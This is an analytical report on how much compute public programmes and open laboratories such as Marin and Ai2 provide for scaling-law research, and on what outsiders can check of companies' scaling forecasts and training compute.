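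In November 2026 the government published an evaluation of AIRR's first phase by the consultants London Economics. *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports its main findings. Universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects at 43 institutions. About two fifths of all users said that access had led to new innovations, products or services. Most also said the benefits justified the effort of applying, though people who have received free computing time are likely to give a favourable answer.

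The evaluators found that AIRR had enough capacity for its users during the period they studied. They also saw early signs that capacity was limiting demand, mainly because the government now gives start-ups time on the machines through its Sovereign AI venture fund. A shortage would probably affect large requests first, since each one uses capacity that could serve many small ones.

Neither finding shows whether AIRR meets the needs of scaling research. The contract notice, BidStats' *Monitoring and Evaluation of the AI Research Resource*, called for an evaluation of whether the programme had improved access to compute and led to more scientific output, a skilled workforce, wider adoption and safer AI. A programme can do well on all of these without supporting any large training runs. Groups that need 70,000 GPU-hours may also not apply to a scheme that offers 10,000, so their demand would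 not appear in the records.

A companion study by the consultants Technopolis estimates future demand, but its figures look far too high. As Salmon reports them, the UK already needs 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year, and national programmes meet about 15 percent of this. Meeting the full need would take about 4 million H100s running all year, more than twice OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025. Fifteen percent of it would be at least 100 times what Isambard-AI can supply in a year. The two figures may count different things, and neither is a safe basis for planning.

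### Europe and Canada

Some public machines elsewhere in Europe are much larger than Isambard-AI. JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in Germany, has about 24,000 GH200 chips. The table shows how long a run would take on each of Isambard-AI, JUPITER and the 10,000 H100s planned for Swiss universities, if it used every chip at 40 percent utilisation. The last row uses Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's capacity.

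| Machine or company | GPUs | 1e23 FLOP | 1e25 FLOP | 1e26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 13 hours | 54 days | 18 months |
| Swiss national initiative | 10,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 10 months |
| JUPITER | about 24,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 4 months |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.7 million H100 equivalents | 2.5 minutes | 4 hours | 41 hours |

These are minimum times. OpenAI's chips are spread across many sites and mostly busy with other work, so the last row is only a measure of scale. Faults would slow the public machines. If a run on Isambard-AI lost a fifth of its GPU time, as the Allen Institute's 32-billion-parameter run did, 54 days would become 67 days and 18 months would become 22 months.

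Canada allocates time on its national computers through an annual competition. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025) reports that the 2025 round met 84 percent of requests for CPU time, but scaling experiments need GPUs. Researchers without an award can still use spare capacity if they are willing to wait. Short jobs that need a few processor cores generally start much sooner than jobs that need hundreds, so the scheduling suits a sweep of small models much better than a validation run.

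### What an award can pay for

The next table shows how many of the experiments described earlier each British award would cover. The basic sweep has six compute budgets, up to 3e20 FLOP, and takes about 2,200 GPU-hours. The tuned sweep tries 16 combinations of settings at every point and takes about 35,000 GPU-hours.

| Award | GPU-hours | FLOP | An experiment that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 10,000 | 1.4e22 | Basic sweep and a run at 1e22 |
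| Rapid Access, for companies | 20,000 | 2.8e22 | Basic sweep and a run at 2e22 |
| Innovator, largest award | 150,000 | 2.1e23 | Tuned sweep and a run at 1e23 |
| AI for science, smaller award | 200,000 | 2.8e23 | Tuned sweep and two runs at 1e23 |
| AI for science, larger award | 1 million | 1.4e24 | Tuned sweep and a run at 1e24 |

A Gateway award of 10,000 GPU-hours lets a group fit a scaling law and test it at an extrapolation factor of about 33, which is further than many published studies go. The fit and the test take about 9,200 GPU-hours, leaving 800 for pilot runs, tuning and failures. That is unlikely to be enough, since Liew and Kato's whole project took about four times as much compute as its longest runs. UKRI allows a single top-up of 5,000 GPU-hours once a group has used over 90 percent of its award. The top-up would cover some tuning, but the group can't count on it when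 planning the sweep.

The largest Innovator award, 150,000 GPU-hours, would support a much stronger experiment. A tuned sweep and a run at 1e23 FLOP take about 105,000 GPU-hours and test the law at an extrapolation factor of 333. The remaining 45,000 would cover considerable preparation, or more than half of a second attempt at the large run. Buying the full 150,000 hours at $2.50 each would cost $375,000, more than most university groups could afford.

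With a million GPU-hours, a group could extrapolate by a factor of more than 3,000 and train a model with about 90 billion parameters. Both the total compute and the distance from the fitted runs would be well beyond those of the Chinchilla test, but the compute would still be a hundredth of 1e26 FLOP.

### Time limits, small awards and priorities

Using 10,000 GPU-hours over three months would keep fewer than five GPUs running continuously. A typical academic researcher already has about four, though they are often older and slower. The award's main advantage is that the group can use many GPUs at once. With 100, it could finish all its training in just over four days.

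The three-month limit is a problem because each stage of a scaling experiment depends on the one before. A group has to get its software working on an unfamiliar machine, find good settings, run the sweep and fit the law before it can choose a validation run. A group that has only used Nvidia chips may lose weeks adapting its code to Zenith's AMD chips. If the validation run fails near the end of the period, there may be no time to repeat it. UKRI doesn't let a group defer its start date after the award and grants extensions only in exceptional circumstances. NAIRR's usual 12 months are more practical for this kind of work.

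Researchers can't realistically combine small awards to do a large run. A run at 1e23 FLOP takes as many GPU-hours as seven Gateway awards provide. UKRI lets researchers apply as often as they like, but each application must stand alone. Its staff sort proposals into three tiers and choose partly at random within the top two, with priority in the top tier for people who have never used AIRR. An applicant with a 50 percent chance each time would have less than a 1 percent chance of winning seven awards in a row. A lottery is a reasonable way to share small awards among many good proposals and saves reviewers' time, but a group can't plan a multi-stage experiment without knowing whether it will have computing time for the next stage.

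Programmes also tend to favour applied science. The NAIRR pilot prioritises areas such as cancer treatment, agriculture, manufacturing and climate. It may consider other AI research "secondarily", according to Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*. Gateway applicants must explain how their project supports the government's industrial strategy, its missions or another policy priority. They must also show what is new in their use of AI, which could count against a group that wants to repeat a published scaling study.

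The rules for Britain's largest awards were stricter. The call for AI in science accepted proposals in materials, nuclear fusion, medicine, engineering biology and quantum technologies, and proposals for new AI models that would help automate scientific discovery. A team studying how models of molecules improve with scale could probably have applied, but one testing a general law for language models would have had to argue that its work served discovery in some other field.

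Governments have good reasons for these priorities. Taxpayers may care more about a better cancer model than about a more accurate loss exponent, and hundreds of small projects train more people than one large run does. The Department of Energy says it caps requests so that it can share its computing hours fairly among projects. Scaling research is unusual because a few large, shared runs can be worth more than many small ones.

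Public programmes could support runs of 1e23 FLOP with little of their capacity. Isambard-AI can supply about 48 million GPU-hours a year if all its chips are always busy. One run would take 0.15 percent of that, and ten would take 1.5 percent. The programmes lack a call that accepts scaling research, makes awards of 100,000 GPU-hours or more and lasts about a year. More hardware would not solve this problem if programmes used it only to make more awards of 10,000 GPU-hours.

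The choice is harder for larger runs. A run at 1e25 FLOP uses as many GPU-hours as 700 Gateway awards, which is more than one award for each of the 414 university projects in AIRR's first phase. A run at 1e26 FLOP uses as many GPU-hours as 7,000 awards. A government could justify a run that large only by sharing the results with every group that gave up computing time for it.

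## Open laboratories that run scaling experiments in public

A group without a large cluster can still study scaling if someone else trains a series of models with one recipe and releases everything. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published the first widely used suite of this kind, Pythia, in 2023. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, researchers have relied on Pythia's shared recipe and checkpoints to study how models memorise information and develop new abilities.

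Pythia is less useful for fitting scaling laws because every model trained on the same amount of data, about 300 billion tokens. That is over 20,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and about 25 for the largest. The only results for other amounts of data come from checkpoints saved partway through training, which understate how well a model trained only that long would do. The largest model scores around chance on MMLU, so researchers can't use Pythia to study how MMLU scores improve with scale. Pythia's training corpus, the Pile, has also gone offline because of copyright problems.

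### Marin's Delphi suite

In May 2026, Marin released Delphi, a suite inspired by Pythia but designed for scaling laws. David Hall and Percy Liang started Marin at Stanford University in 2024, and Google donated computing time on its TPUs. Marin's full-time engineers now work for Open Athena, a non-profit that aims to give academics access to the most advanced AI. Hall (2026) reports in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that Marin grew from one full-time employee to ten in its first year at Open Athena.

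Marin's *About Delphi* describes a recipe for choosing a model and its training settings for a given compute budget. It also describes a set of models trained with that recipe at budgets from 3e18 to 1e23 FLOP, and a scaling law that predicts the larger models from the smaller ones.

To avoid tuning every point of the sweep, Marin starts from reference settings for a run of 2.5 billion tokens and adjusts them by rule. The rules are related to μP, but they also correct the learning rate for the amount of data, multiplying it by:

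(2.5 billion / D)^0.3

The largest Delphi model trained on 628 billion tokens, so the correction alone cuts its learning rate to about 19 percent of the reference value.

Two other choices avoid problems that affected earlier studies. Warm-up takes the first tenth of training, so even a short run finishes it, whereas some of Kaplan and colleagues' small models spent all their steps warming up. The optimiser, AdamH, keeps each of the network's main weight matrices at its initial overall size, so weight decay has no effect and doesn't need tuning.

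Before training the largest model, which has 25 billion parameters, Marin published a forecast of its final loss that was within 0.2 percent of the result. Marin adds that the forecast used "300× less compute than the training run itself", which must refer to the largest run in the fit, not to all the runs together. The sweep's models go up to 3e20 FLOP, and Marin held out the best models at 1e21, 1e22 and 1e23 FLOP for testing. Dividing 1e23 by 3e20 gives 333, which also fits the title of Marin's original post, *Scaling Laws That Extrapolate 300× Past the Fit*. If the whole sweep had used 300 times less compute than the final run, it would have had only 3.3e20 FLOP, barely enough for one model at its largest budget. A sweep typically uses about ten times that much, so this one probably used closer to 30 times less compute than the final run.

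The extrapolation factor is therefore about 333, compared with about 190 in the Chinchilla test. Delphi's test is also more direct, because Marin predicted a loss and then measured it. Delphi's test includes two held-out runs at intermediate sizes, which the Chinchilla test lacked.

The forecast's error of 0.2 percent is small even relative to how little losses change with compute. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the best loss falls from about 2.46 at 3e20 FLOP to 2.00 at 1e23. An error of 0.2 percent is then about 0.004, or roughly 1 percent of the improvement. If the fitted exponent had been wrong by only 0.02, the forecast would have missed by about 0.035. The result is therefore strong evidence that the trend held over this range.

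Some luck was probably involved, since Kaplan and colleagues estimated that changing a run's random starting point moves the loss by about 0.02. Marin trained held-out models with several random seeds and released them, so outsiders can measure how much the loss varies between seeds.

At the prices used in earlier sections, the 1e23 FLOP run would cost $176,000 on rented H100s. One run each at 1e21 and 1e22 would add about $19,000. The sweep would cost around $5,500 if it was about as dense as the six-budget example, which also stops at 3e20. About 97 percent of the total would go to the three larger runs that test the law, even before counting the repeated seeds.

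### Delphi's benchmark forecasts

Marin also forecast scores on MMLU, GSM8K (school math problems), and HumanEval (programming problems). Scores stay near chance below about 1e21 FLOP, so the team used the two-step method described earlier. They first extrapolated soft metrics, using the probability of the answer options for multiple-choice tests and bits per byte (a form of loss) for tests that require a written answer. They then converted these into scores with the S-shaped curve, which they fitted to other developers' models instead of their own.

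The second step uses outside models that already exist, so it takes little compute and avoids training several larger models just to find the shape of the accuracy curve. Its weak point is the assumption that better probabilities translate into correct answers at the same rate for Delphi's models as for everyone else's. A developer that trained on far more exam-style questions might get a different curve. The benchmark forecasts therefore rest on more assumptions than the loss forecast, and the 0.2 percent figure does not measure their accuracy.

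Marin released Delphi's sweep models, held-out models and intermediate checkpoints, along with the data behind every figure in its post and a link to the training log for every data point. It also published code that rebuilds the exact training mixture from public sources. Anyone can drop some of the runs, try another formula and see whether the forecast would still have been right. Outsiders can't do this with a company's scaling law unless the company releases its runs. Marin had earlier released the 255 models that Held and colleagues trained, but none used more than 1e20 FLOP, which was too little to test a long extrapolation.

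### How a pre-registered forecast works

Medical researchers register a trial before it begins so that they can't change its goals after seeing the results. Marin's forecasts work in a similar way:

1. The team settles the architecture, the data and the rules for choosing hyperparameters.
2. It trains a series of smaller models by those rules and fits a scaling law to their losses.
3. It posts the predicted loss in a public, dated record on GitHub, together with the details of the planned run.
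4. It streams the training log live, so outsiders can follow the loss as it falls.
5. When the run ends, anyone can compare the final loss with the forecast.

Several tests described earlier, including those by Porian and colleagues and by Gadre and colleagues, lacked this protection. Their results can still be right, but a researcher who knows the answer may unintentionally choose the formula or the runs that lead to it. A public forecast also makes failures visible, whereas a laboratory that tests its laws in private can publish only the successes.

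Pre-registration has limits because the team that makes the forecast also controls the run. If it changes the recipe halfway through, the comparison no longer tests the original law. A forecast is more informative with a margin of error, since otherwise readers have to decide afterwards how close is close enough. If the final loss is lower than predicted, the model is better than expected, but the forecast was still wrong.

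Dial (2026) argues in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* that a pre-registered forecast is meaningful only if the team works hard on it and launches with an architecture it trusts to scale predictably. This is sensible for an expensive run, but it means that Marin's record, while showing how predictable a carefully chosen design can be, doesn't show whether untried designs would be as predictable.

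### Forecasts for mixture-of-experts models

Delphi's models are dense, but many recent large models use a mixture of experts, in which a small network called a router sends each token to a few of many specialised blocks. The parameters used for each token, called active parameters, are far fewer than the total, and only they count towards training compute in the 6ND rule. A scaling law fitted to dense models doesn't predict the loss of a mixture-of-experts model, so Marin had to fit new laws.

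In spring 2026 Marin started training a model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active, on one trillion tokens. The team predicted a loss of 2.252 (Liang 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). Hall reported that the final loss was within 1 percent of that prediction, and a summary published with Liang's announcement says it was lower than predicted. If both are right, the final loss was between about 2.23 and 2.25.

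Marin then trained Snowball, with 67 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active, on 10 trillion tokens. It also finished within 1 percent of its target. The table includes a fourth run, which Marin finished in November 2026. The compute figures for the last two runs come from the 6ND rule.

| Run | Active parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens per active parameter | Loss compared with forecast |
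|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi 25B | 25 billion | 1e23 | 25 | Within 0.2 percent |
| 129B mixture of experts | 16 billion | 1e23 | about 60 | Within 1 percent |
| Snowball | 2 billion | 1.2e23 | 5,000 | Within 1 percent |
| 535B mixture of experts | 23 billion | 2.5e24 | about 780 | On track two weeks into the run |

Snowball's result is useful because developers often train small models for much longer than the compute-optimal amount, and few public tests go as far as 5,000 tokens per parameter. But "within 1 percent" is a looser standard than Delphi met. On the loss scale of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, 1 percent is about 0.02, or 4 to 5 percent of the improvement between 3e20 and 1e23 FLOP. An error that large can hide a modest difference between two designs.

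The runs also give a public measure of how much compute a better recipe saves. Hall reports that the 129-billion-parameter run was, in theory, 6.7 times as efficient as Delphi's recipe. Matching its loss with a Delphi model would therefore take about 6.7e23 FLOP and cost nearly $1.2 million instead of $176,000. On the TPUs Marin used, the speedup was only 3.6 times, which suggests that the new design used the chips about half as efficiently. Cost estimates that assume 40 percent utilisation are therefore probably too low for this kind of model.

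### The 535-billion-parameter run

Marin's largest run used 768 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for about 80 days. The Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation, the charity of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife, paid for the computing, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). The run used about four times as much compute as Chinchilla, but only a fortieth of 1e26 FLOP.

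*Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) reports utilisation of 21.5 percent. The 1.5 million GPU-hours would cost about $14 million at the $9.52 per GPU-hour quoted earlier for the closely related B200. The same FLOP would cost $4.4 million on H100s at 40 percent utilisation, so the price of such a test depends heavily on the chip and its utilisation.

The team set the learning rate for this run with a formula fitted to smaller models:

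learning rate = 0.0876 × D^(−0.346) × width^(−0.345) × √(tokens per step)

Marin's formula gives a learning rate of about 0.00076 for a model with a layer width of 6,144 that trains on 18 trillion tokens at 46.1 million tokens per step. That rate applies to the parts of the network that use the Adam optimiser, and most of the weight matrices use a rate 13/3 times as high. Step Law's formula raises the learning rate when a model trains on more data, while Marin's lowers it unless the batch grows too. The two teams use different optimisers, so a group can't safely use one team's formula with the other's recipe.

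Marin predicted the model's result on Paloma, a benchmark that measures loss on many kinds of text, from runs 300 times smaller. The largest of these smaller runs would have used about 8e21 FLOP, more than most published sweeps use for any single run. In early September, Hall wrote that the full run was "lining up with our predictions". The full run finished on November 5.

This forecast is a weaker test of a scaling law than Delphi's, even though the run was 25 times larger. Open Athena said at the start that it would keep improving the model during training, and that the forecast was therefore a lower bound on performance. It later changed the data mixture and extended the context length from about 4,000 tokens to 65,000. If the final loss is lower than predicted, it will be hard to tell whether the law predicted too high a loss or the changes helped. Only a clearly worse result would count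 against the forecast. For a clean test, the team would have had to give up improvements to its best model, which is hard to justify when it gets one chance at this scale.

Marin's other public records describe the small experiments behind the run. In one, the team trained three small models that differed only in the learning rate of their embeddings. Each model used 9e18 FLOP, or about $16 of H100 time. At the normal rate, the largest jump in gradient size was about 6 times the median. At 1.2 times the normal rate it was about 60 times the median, and at 1.4 times it was about 700. The model at the normal rate looked healthy on its own, so the team found the weakness only by raising the rate. Dial reports that treating the embeddings differently in the optimiser solved the problem.

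Marin used a larger set of experiments to choose its training data. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how Marin combined 152 open datasets and sorted the documents into 200 groups by topic and quality. The team then ran just over 1,000 small training experiments with different mixtures and fitted a regression that predicts benchmark scores from the share of each group. It released the results, so other researchers can fit their own regressions without repeating the runs. The method assumes that the best mixture for small models is also best for a far larger one. Zhou and colleagues found that this assumption can fail when a long run repeats a small source more often than the short runs did.

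### Ai2 and Olmicro

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), in Seattle, trains larger fully open models than most academic groups can. Its 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model needed about 1.1e24 FLOP by the 6ND rule, ten times as much as Delphi's largest run. The 977,000 GPU-hours it used would cost about $2.4 million. Ai2 released the finished model, checkpoints, code and training data, which researchers need to trace a model's output to the text it was trained on. Ai2 says outside researchers have used its open releases to find unintended behaviours and gaps in medical knowledge, trace the origins of a model's reasoning, and study how models reuse human-written text.

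In 2025 Ai2 won a $152 million award to build open AI models and infrastructure for science, with $75 million from NSF and $77 million from Nvidia. Ai2 says the first systems, based on Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips, have since come into use. If Ai2 could spend the entire award on H100 time at $2.50 an hour, it would get about 8.6e25 FLOP, slightly less than a single 1e26 FLOP run would need. The award is large for a non-profit, but it can't pay for a scaling series that ends with a frontier-size run.

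Keeping staff is also a problem. Nathan Lambert, one of the best-known members of the Olmo team, left in 2026. In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, he describes a "rebuild" at the institute and says its best work is research infrastructure, because publishing recipes lets many other people ask precise questions about training. He also writes that researchers who might once have become professors are moving to companies, partly for money. Losing experienced people may make it harder for a laboratory to run large experiments, even when it has the chips.

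Ai2 still trains models from scratch, though its latest suite is much smaller than Olmo 3. Olmicro, released on November 30, 2026, has five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Most of their layers are recurrent and need less memory than standard attention on long texts. The table compares the smallest and largest models. Its compute and cost figures cover only pre-training and use the same assumptions as before.

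| | Olmicro 275M | Olmicro 2.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training tokens | 423 billion | 5.07 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | about 1,500 | about 1,900 |
| Compute (FLOP) | 7e20 | 8.2e22 |
| Reported training time | About a day on 8 B300s | About a week on 128 B300s |
| Cost on rented H100s | $1,200 | $144,000 |
| Average benchmark score | 27.4 | 56.5 |

A university group could repeat the smallest run, which would take a typical lab's four A100s about 16 days. The largest run would take the same GPUs more than five years, so releasing that model saves other researchers far more computing time.

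Ai2 fitted a straight line to the scores of the four smaller models, with model size on a logarithmic scale, and predicted the score of the largest to within 0.3 points. This is encouraging because benchmark scores are usually harder to forecast than loss. But the largest model has only about twice as many parameters as the next one, which means roughly four times the compute if the data grew in proportion. Ai2 also published the comparison with the finished models, not as a forecast beforehand. The line can't continue for long, because it rises by about 29 points for every tenfold increase in parameters and would reach a score of 100 at just over 80 billion parameters.

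The suite's small models let researchers study some abilities with less compute. The 275-million-parameter model answers multiple-choice questions well above chance. Its training, including two later stages, took about 1e21 FLOP, close to the amount at which Marin found that scores begin to rise. Researchers can therefore watch an ability develop in a model that fits on one desktop GPU, whereas Pythia's largest model, with 12 billion parameters, scores at about chance on MMLU.

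Olmicro is less suitable for fitting the standard loss formula because its smallest and largest models have similar ratios of tokens to parameters. Kricheli and colleagues identified this weakness in many published designs. A group could get around it by using the 1,707 intermediate checkpoints to run short cooldowns from several points in each model's training.

Open laboratories have shown much less about reinforcement learning than about pre-training. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) reports that open software for reinforcement learning is immature and that little high-quality data is public, while other new laboratories buy private datasets and build their own systems. Marin places Snowball, after this stage of training, nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. Lambert thinks that fully open recipes for later training are falling further behind.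 An outsider checking a pre-training scaling law can now start from Delphi's complete records, but neither Marin nor Ai2 has released a comparable suite for reinforcement learning.

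## What outsiders can check about scaling at the largest companies

Anyone can refit Marin's scaling law from its records. The largest companies have published only a few forecasts, some loss curves and occasional totals, so outsiders have to estimate much of the data they would need to refit those companies' scaling laws.

### The GPT-4 and Llama 3 forecasts

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, from March 2023, contains the best-known scaling forecast by a company. OpenAI trained smaller models by the same method, none with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted their losses to:

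L = a × C^b + c

C is training compute and c is the floor. The forecast closely matched GPT-4's final loss on held-out code from OpenAI's own codebase. OpenAI says it made the forecast shortly after the run began, without using any partial results.

OpenAI's extrapolation factor of 10,000 is about 30 times Delphi's, but OpenAI did not publish the fitted constants or the absolute compute of any run. Its chart shows the compute of the smaller runs only as fractions of GPT-4's. OpenAI also withheld the model's size, hardware and data. It published the forecast together with the result, so outsiders can't tell whether it had made other forecasts that failed.

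Meta disclosed far more about Llama 3 in July 2024. Its IsoFLOP sweep used budgets from 6e18 to 1e22 FLOP and models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters. Meta extrapolated the resulting scaling law by a factor of 3,800, to 3.8e25 FLOP, and got an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. The model it trained had 405 billion parameters and used 15.6 trillion tokens.

Meta's published formula for the best number of training tokens, 0.29 × C^0.53, is hard to use. At 3.8e25 FLOP, it gives about 10.5 trillion instead of the 16.55 trillion Meta reports. Two decimal places are too few for the exponent, because at that scale a change of 0.01 changes the answer by a factor of 1.8.

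A sweep like Meta's would cost roughly $176,000 on rented H100s, and the final training run about $67 million. A well-funded academic group could therefore repeat the sweep but not the final run. Meta trained only one model at the largest scale, so its result doesn't show that the recommended split between model size and training data was the best.

### What companies disclosed in 2025 and 2026

Chinese developers that release their models' weights often give the number of parameters and training tokens, so anyone can estimate the final run's compute with the 6ND rule. They usually say less about the experiments behind it. DeepSeek's late-2024 report on V3 gives the GPU-hours for the official training run and says the total excludes earlier research and ablations. Alibaba's 2025 report on Qwen3 says the team used scaling-law studies to tune hyperparameters, but omits the formulas and the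 runs.

Moonshot's 2025 report on Kimi K2 gives a result from the company's scaling law for sparsity, the ratio of all the experts in a mixture-of-experts model to those active for each token. Raising sparsity from 8 to 48 cut the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 1.69. StepFun has gone furthest in letting outsiders check its work, since other researchers have been able to replay its Step Law runs.

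The leading American companies rarely publish even the size of their models. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training compute was among the topics companies were most secretive about. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The scores also cover topics such as data and the effects of deployed models, so a high score doesn't mean a company has published its scaling experiments.

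In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released pre-training loss data, which both had long kept secret. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports OpenAI's losses since GPT-3.5. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to use loss as a shared measure when they agree on safety limits. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, responded with Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

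The table gives some of the figures, as reported by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The last column is an index that Anthropic calculates from many benchmarks.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
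| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

The two companies measured loss on different text, so losses can be compared only between models from the same company. The index scores are not strictly comparable either, because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal set-up and OpenAI's models in their public ones.

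Reinforcement learning explains why o3 scores far above GPT-4.5 despite a worse pre-training loss. It also explains why the two Claude Sonnet models score more than ten points apart despite equal losses. Even an accurate law for pre-training loss would not have predicted these gains.

The disclosures also don't let outsiders fit a scaling law, because both companies show loss against time, not compute. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

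Better algorithms, better data or much larger runs could each produce that bend. A commenter on the forum LessWrong argues in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then applied the accumulated research all at once and rapidly increased compute. That is plausible, but nobody outside OpenAI can test it without knowing how much compute each run used.

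The missing loss floor causes a similar problem. Suppose OpenAI's losses fall toward the floor as a power law in compute with an exponent of −0.15, as in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. The drop from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra then corresponds to 6 times the compute if the floor is 0.3, 18 times if it is 0.5 and 69 times if it is 0.6. The published points are consistent with all three floors.

Measurement problems could also explain part of the curve's shape. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens. OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out dataset is small. Mowshowitz doubts that the acceleration is an artefact. Anthropic's losses also fell faster in 2026, so a fault in OpenAI's test is less likely to be the main cause.

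### Estimating compute from the outside

When a company doesn't publish its training compute, outsiders can estimate it with the 6ND rule, or they can convert GPU-hours to compute using the number of chips, the length of the run and an assumed utilisation. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* describes a public database built on both methods.

DeepSeek's V3 is a good test because the company disclosed the inputs for each. It uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

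6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3e24 FLOP

Pre-training took about 2.66 million H800 GPU-hours. At 40 percent utilisation, that gives:

2.66 million × 1.42e18 ≈ 3.8e24 FLOP

The results differ by about 15 percent. An outsider who knew only the GPU-hours and assumed utilisation was between 20 and 50 percent would estimate 1.9e24 to 4.7e24 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives 4e24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on V3.

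For closed models, most of these inputs are guesses. The same newsletter estimates that OpenAI's o1 took 4e25 FLOP to train, ten times as much as DeepSeek-R1, but calls this a "speculative guesstimate". The estimate assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that later training added little compute.

Epoch AI labels each estimate in its database by how far off it might be, and its *Changelog* defines the labels as 90 percent confidence intervals. The table applies these intervals to an estimate of 1e26 FLOP. The last column shows how long training compute, growing 4.3-fold a year, would take to grow by the possible error in one direction.

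| Label | Possible error | Range (FLOP) | Equivalent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times either way | 3.3e25 to 3e26 | 9 months |
| Likely | 10 times | 1e25 to 1e27 | 19 months |
| Speculative | 30 times | 3.3e24 to 3e27 | 28 months |

If the error range for the lowest label applies to the o1 figure, the true value could be anywhere from 1.3e24 to 1.2e27 FLOP, and the tenfold gap between o1 and DeepSeek-R1 might not exist.

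The growth rate comes from Our World in Data, which charts Epoch AI's data on 1,102 notable models. About half have no compute figure. Many of these are the newest leading models, so the database has the least compute data on the models that matter most to claims about the frontier. The highest estimate is about 9.4e26 FLOP, for GPT-6 Astra.

### Separating compute from better algorithms

Analysts use these estimates to work out how much of AI's progress comes from larger training runs. One example is *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which Google DeepMind funded.

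First, they put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, using 1,324 test scores. Their formula for a model's score on a benchmark is:

score = σ(α × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is again an S-shaped function, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. Two models can be compared through the benchmarks that link them, even if they haven't taken the same tests. This step uses no compute data. It shows frontier capability rising by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

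Next, they related capability to training compute F:

capability = k × ln F + b

The slope k is the return to compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The researchers measured k using three generations of Meta's Llama models, since models within a generation share a recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average k was 0.168. With k fixed at that value, they calculated b for each frontier model and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

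This result is very uncertain. The slope from Llama 2 alone gives a 4-fold gain per year, while the slope from Llama 3.1 gives a 20-fold gain. Across all three generations, the confidence intervals run from 1, which would mean no algorithmic progress, to 50, which would far exceed the growth in compute.

The formula also assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a mixture of experts is 1.1 times as efficient as a dense model at 1e20 FLOP but 4 times as efficient at 1e25 FLOP. If real innovations follow this pattern, some apparent algorithmic progress depends on having more compute.

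Outsiders can measure algorithmic progress directly, but only in small runs. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with public recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 1e19 FLOP, which costs about $18 a run, newer data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the combined gain is 44 times over six years, or about 1.9 times a year.

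That is far below Ho and colleagues' central estimate of 6. The experiments leave out reinforcement learning, unpublished company methods and any innovation that helps only at large scale, so one would expect a lower figure. They can't show which of these omissions accounts for the difference.

### Anthropic's correction and what it changes

In the December post, Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 1e26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates had typically been too high. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress accounted for most of the recent gains in capability, and that a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 1e26 FLOP. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which fits the evidence that companies use most of their research compute for things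 other than final runs.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, separately disclosed the same thing and added that many of the models used much less. According to a comment in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on LessWrong, McCandlish later clarified that the total includes reinforcement learning.

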